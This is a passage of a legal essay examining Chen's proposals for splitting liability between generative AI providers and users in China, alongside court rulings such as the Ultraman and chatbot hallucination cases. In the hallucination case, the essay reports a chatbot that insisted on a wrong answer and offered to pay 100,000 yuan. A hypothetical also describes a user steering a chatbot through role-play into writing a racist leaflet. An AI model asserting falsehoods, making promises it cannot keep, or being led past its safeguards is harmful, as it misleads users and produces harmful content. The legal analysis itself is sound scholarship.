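The easiest proposal to carry out is for companies and users to do more of the checking. Chen argues that companies already have a commercial reason to prevent insults and hate speech, because the public will boycott a product known for them. Companies also know their own systems best, so he asks them to strengthen their internal checks. He wants users to have more ways to report problems and to understand better how the systems work. He would also hold users to clearer ethical rules, since what they type may become training data.

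Part of this is already law. Article 15 requires providers to offer a convenient way to complain and to publish how they will respond and how quickly. Article 18 lets users report breaches directly to the authorities. But people report what they notice, and companies fear boycotts over what offends their customers. An insult is likely to bring complaints within minutes, while the viewers who believed in Xiaohai saw nothing to complain about and their sympathy helped sales.

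## Answering for harm: how Chen would divide liability between provider and user

When filters and complaint channels miss harmful output, Article 9 of the Interim Measures holds the provider responsible. Chen thinks this goes too far in some cases, and he ends his article by proposing how to divide liability between the provider and the user who typed the prompt. Chinese courts have since ruled on the same question. One rejected strict liability (liability regardless of fault), as Chen did, but two others demanded more of image platforms than he would.

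### The provider as content producer

Article 5 of the April draft made providers responsible "as the producer of the content generated by the product" (English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Translation*). Article 9 of the final text makes them bear the responsibility of a producer of online information content "in accordance with the law".

The new wording may be narrower than it looks. "Producer of online information content" is a category from China's 2020 rules on internet content. In AppInChina's English translation of those rules, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, producers must obey the law, respect public order and morals, and avoid harming national interests, the public interest or other people's rights. These duties don't settle who compensates a cartoonist when an image generator copies a character. A reader of the draft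 could conclude that the provider always would, but the phrase "in accordance with the law" in the new wording arguably leaves the question to the Civil Code and the Copyright Law.

Chen, by contrast, thinks Article 9 significantly increases the provider's "product liability", a label that a Hangzhou court later rejected for chatbots. He reports that the draft rule was widely discussed, and that critics argued it burdened providers inappropriately and would hold the technology back. His note cites only two newspaper columns of his own from April 2023, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) made a similar criticism that June. It called the draft's Article 5 "an extremely onerous obligation", because a provider would have to answer for whatever any user generated with an unpredictable system.

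Two other changes in the final text help Chen's case, though he mentions neither. Article 4 now extends the draft's content rules for providers of generative AI to its users. Article 9 now requires providers to sign an agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties. This agreement can settle how provider and user divide a loss, but it cannot bind a third party defamed by the chatbot's output.

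### When the user becomes the producer

Chen accepts Article 9 as the starting point. The provider is responsible for the whole process of generation, including the data and the algorithm, so it should normally answer for the result. But Chen argues that a user who deliberately induces the system to produce false, illegal or infringing content should count as the producer and bear the legal responsibility.

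Earlier in the article, Chen states the exception more broadly, saying that the user is typically liable if the infringement results from the user's "own operation or instructions", while the provider may be liable if a design defect caused it. This version covers far more cases, because almost every output results from an instruction. If a baker asks for a shop logo and gets a copy of a restaurant chain's, it could make the baker liable for an innocent request.

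The version that requires deliberate inducement is fairer, but someone then has to prove what the user intended. The best evidence is usually the record of the conversation, which the provider holds, and the provider has an interest in showing that the inducement was deliberate. Chen does not say who carries the burden of proof.

### What the provider must have done

Chen believes a provider that has met its duty of care should not face strict liability, because providers contribute to innovation and strict liability would discourage the technology's development and sale. How much care a provider owes depends on the content.

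Chen is strictest about content that breaches the "four basic principles", discriminates by race, or spreads cults. He would hold the provider directly liable for such content, with no exemption, because he thinks providers can control it despite the technical difficulties. The "four basic principles" are almost certainly the Four Cardinal Principles that Deng Xiaoping set out in 1979, which include the leadership of the Communist Party.

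This is hard to reconcile with his view that even developers cannot predict a model's output. No filter catches everything, so if a careful provider is still liable for whatever its filter misses, that is effectively strict liability. Chen rejects strict liability as a general rule but reintroduces it for the content the state cares about most.

For ordinary infringement, such as a picture that copies someone's character, Chen would apply the safe harbour rule, which protects an online intermediary from liability for its users' content if it acts promptly once notified. He argues that generative AI is more autonomous than traditional internet services, so if those services deserve this protection, AI providers do too. In his adapted version, the provider has to delete the content from its own systems and tell the user to delete any copy. It can restore the content if the user maintains, or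 the provider itself decides, that there is no infringement.

If a court eventually finds that the content did infringe, liability depends on what each party did in the meantime:

| What happened after the complaint | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The provider deleted the content, told the user to do the same, and did not restore it | Not the provider |
| The user refused to delete it | The user |
| The provider restored it on its own initiative | The provider |
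| The provider failed to delete it or to tell the user in time | The provider |
| The provider restored it because the user insisted | Chen does not say |

The last row matters in practice because a user's protest is the most likely reason for a provider to restore anything. A provider that reads Chen cautiously would never do so, even when the user is right.

### Promising not to do it again

Deleting one picture does not stop the model from producing it again, so Chen adds a second remedy, a promise not to repeat the output. In a note, he cites *Cache-22*, an American article on defamation in Google's autocomplete, which also composes text as the user types.

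For "high-risk" content, the provider must promise not to generate the same content or anything similar. For ordinary infringement, deleting the content and notifying the user does not imply any promise. If the provider does become liable, its promise should cover only the "same" content, and a court should consider the provider's efforts, the state of the technology and the cost. Chen thinks "similar" is too vague and too onerous for now, but he would extend the promise to similar content once providers can check for it at a reasonable cost.

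Chen never defines "high-risk". The term probably includes the content for which he allows no exemption, but it could also cover other content, such as instructions for making a weapon. He also leaves open whether the operating company should bear supplementary liability. That would depend on how far the infringement spread, how much damage it did and whether the company could have contained it.

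### A copied badger

Suppose someone making a birthday card asks an image generator for a cartoon badger in a raincoat, and the result is nearly identical to a character owned by an animation studio. The user had never heard of the character and so did not deliberately induce the resemblance, which means the provider remains the producer.

The studio sees the card on social media and complains. If the provider deletes its stored copy and tells the user to delete theirs, it owes the studio nothing. If the user ignores the message and prints 200 more cards, the user is liable. But if the provider decides that the badger is different enough, restores the picture, and loses in court, the provider is liable and must promise not to generate it again.

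The next day another customer asks for a badger in a raincoat and gets one facing the other way. The provider has arguably kept its promise, because the new picture is only similar to the first. The studio has to find the new picture and complain again. For a popular character, it could have to keep doing this indefinitely, and it would learn only of the pictures that people chose to publish.

### A provoked racist leaflet

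Suppose a user gets a chatbot to play a character in a novel, gradually steers it into writing a racist leaflet, then prints the leaflet and hands it out.

Chen treats a user who deliberately induces harmful content as its producer and holds them responsible, but he holds the provider directly liable for racial discrimination, with no exemptions. He does not say which rule prevails when a user deliberately induces racially discriminatory content, or whether both parties should be liable. The defence he wants for malicious attacks complicates this further, since a determined effort to get round a chatbot's safeguards could well count as such an attack.

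Holding only the user liable gives the provider less reason to strengthen safeguards that a persistent person can get around within hours. But if the provider is always liable, any user, including a competitor's employee, can deliberately create liability for it.

A better solution would separate the duty to the regulator from the duty to pay damages. The provider would have to stop the output and correct the system however the leaflet came about, as Article 14 already requires for unlawful content it discovers. Whether it also owed compensation would depend on how hard the user had to work to get the leaflet. A chatbot's writing it at the first request would be much stronger evidence of poor safeguards than its writing it after three hours of trickery. Article 14 also requires providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service, and to keep records and report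 them. This suggests the departments expected both providers and users to face consequences.

### Deleting what nobody hosts

The safe harbour suits generative AI poorly because it was designed for services that store what other people upload. A video site can remove a pirated film because it is a file in a known place, and the site deserves some protection because someone else uploaded it. A generative model produces new output each time, so there may be nothing to remove except a line in one person's chat history, and the provider's own system composed the content. Article 9 also calls the provider a producer, while the safe harbour protects parties that are not producers.

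Chen's argument from autonomy answers only part of this. A provider that cannot foresee an output is less to blame for it, which is a good reason against strict liability. But the system's autonomy also means there is often no other author to sue. If a video site escapes liability, the victim can still sue the uploader. But if a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, a user who asked an innocent question is not at fault, and under Chen's scheme the victim may have nobody to sue.

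Chen recognises part of the problem. He writes that the meaning of notice and deletion needs clarifying for AI, and concedes that the safe harbour might not apply at all. He also points out that generated content is usually private between the provider and one user, rather than kept on a public platform. That is a fair reply where the harm comes from publication, since deleting the two copies may end it. But privacy also keeps rights holders from seeing the output, so they cannot complain about it.

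A court in Munich took nearly the opposite view in June 2026, holding that Google can be directly liable for false answers in its AI summaries (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The judges distinguished the summaries from ordinary search results, reasoning that a summary is distinct content attributable to Google. German law does not apply in China, but Chen's analogy leaves out the distinction the judges drew.

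### The 2024 version

Chen returned to liability in an article with Jiaying Chen, *China's Legal Practices Concerning Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* (Chen and Chen, 2024), and the journal published the article's reviews. One reviewer asked them to expand on how the safe harbour would apply to AI and how fault liability should change, suggesting that this could make the article more original. They replied that they had expanded the discussion of the safe harbour, but their reply did not mention fault liability.

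In a published passage of only two paragraphs, Chen writes that providers are liable if they fail to meet specified duties and take necessary precautions. Their special obligations should cover only reasonably foreseeable risks, in areas such as national security and public safety. Providers should screen for terrorism and obscenity in advance, but the safe harbour should protect a provider that is not at fault when the infringement is not public.

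The limit to foreseeable risks is an improvement because it softens the rule that made careful providers liable for every forbidden sentence. The article also defends fault as a basis for liability, arguing that human values and intentions influence every stage of an algorithm's design and use. But it omits the promises about "same" and "similar" content and the user who counts as producer, so it does not resolve the case of the racist leaflet. It also never explains what deletion means for a system that can generate the content again.

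### The Ultraman rulings

The first Chinese rulings on infringing AI output concerned Ultraman, a Japanese science-fiction superhero. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of the character when users typed its name. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that the court found that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the work, and awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

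The company argued that it had only connected its site to another firm's model. The court held that this still made it a provider under the Interim Measures, but refused to order it to delete Ultraman pictures from the training data because it had not trained the model.

The court based compensation on fault and found the company careless because it had no complaint mechanism, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. All three failures can be checked by looking at a website, so this test of care is more usable than anything in Chen's article. Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, add that the focus on care shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant. That would ease Chen's worry that victims cannot prove how an opaque algorithm harmed them.

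The court went further than Chen on preventing repetition. The company had blocked some keywords, but at trial other prompts related to Ultraman still produced similar pictures. The court ordered the company to continue blocking until such prompts produced nothing substantially similar to the protected images. This order is close to the promise about "similar" content that Chen thought too heavy for ordinary infringement, though the court also said it did not want to overburden providers.

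The same rights holder sued a second company in Hangzhou, which the law firm CMS's case tracker identifies as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology. The company's users could upload pictures of Ultraman to train a LoRA, a small add-on that makes a general image model reliably reproduce a particular character or style, and then share the add-on with others. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform on 25 September 2024, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on 30 December.

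The platform invoked the safe harbour and lost. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court accepted that users had supplied the infringing material but held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement. The character was famous, the platform had promoted the add-ons on its homepage, and it earned money from memberships. It also began blocking infringing content only after the lawsuit, which showed it could have done so earlier. The claimant had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 30,000 (about $4,200), including costs.

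This ruling shows an omission in Chen's scheme. He makes the provider liable if it fails to act on a complaint. China's Civil Code also makes an online service liable if it should have known about an infringement and did nothing, and the Hangzhou court found that this platform should have known. Under Chen's rule, a platform could advertise Ultraman add-ons on its homepage and not be liable unless it failed to act on a complaint.

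A platform can still win such a case. In November 2025, the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai considered an add-on that reproduced Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that the court held the user who had trained and published the add-on directly liable, but found that the platform had taken reasonable care. This outcome is closest to Chen's division of liability between user and provider.

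In both add-on cases, the platform stored something it could take down. In Guangzhou there was only a model that could keep generating the character, and the court ordered the platform to prevent this. The rulings are consistent with a division Chen did not draw, in which a platform must delete what it hosts and use technical prevention where it hosts nothing.

### A chatbot's false promise

The Hangzhou Internet Court dealt with a plain factual error in a later case. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and the chatbot described a campus inaccurately. When the user objected, it insisted that it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

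The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* calls the ruling the first of its kind in China. The lawyer Ivy Liang dates it to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) says the court's notice appeared on 29 December 2025.

The promise to pay did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had not used it to express an intention to pay. On the claim for harm, the court classed the chatbot as a service, so it applied the Civil Code's ordinary rule of fault liability instead of strict liability for defective products. According to the People's Court Daily, the court reasoned that a chatbot has no single specific use and no workable quality standard, that its output is not normally highly dangerous, that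 the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates, and that strict liability might hold the industry back.

Chen had made the last two arguments in 2023, but there is no sign that the judges took them from him. Other lawyers had raised the same concerns, and the court relied on the Civil Code, the Product Quality Law and the Interim Measures.

The court then said that care requires a provider to strictly review content that the law forbids, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault, no proof of loss, and no sign that the error had affected the user's application.

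The duty on forbidden content resembles Chen's strictest category. The Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao, commenting on the case in the same newspaper, calls it a duty of result, meaning that the provider is at fault once the system generates illegal content. "Strict review" could instead mean a milder duty to check thoroughly. The case did not test the difference, because a wrong campus is not illegal content. It also did not involve a user who set out to provoke the answer.

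### Harms that deletion cannot repair

Fault liability is not settled for every kind of harm. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, finds the principles of liability still confused. Zhu would keep ordinary fault as the general rule but presume fault when a provider, acting as a processor of personal information, infringes someone's rights. If a chatbot invented a criminal record for a real person, the provider would have to prove that it had been careful. Article 9 already gives providers the responsibilities of personal information processors, but Chen's scheme has no separate liability rule for harm they cause in that role.

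His scheme also assumes that the provider is trying to run a lawful service. A safe harbour makes little sense for a company whose business is producing unlawful content. For example, Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) for mass-producing fake product endorsements.

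Physical injury is the hardest case for Chen's remedies. The Hangzhou court would require more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling, but the user in the campus case had not proved any loss, so the court did not have to decide what a provider owes when a false answer injures someone. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug and the patient is injured, deleting the answer and promising not to repeat it will not repair the injury.
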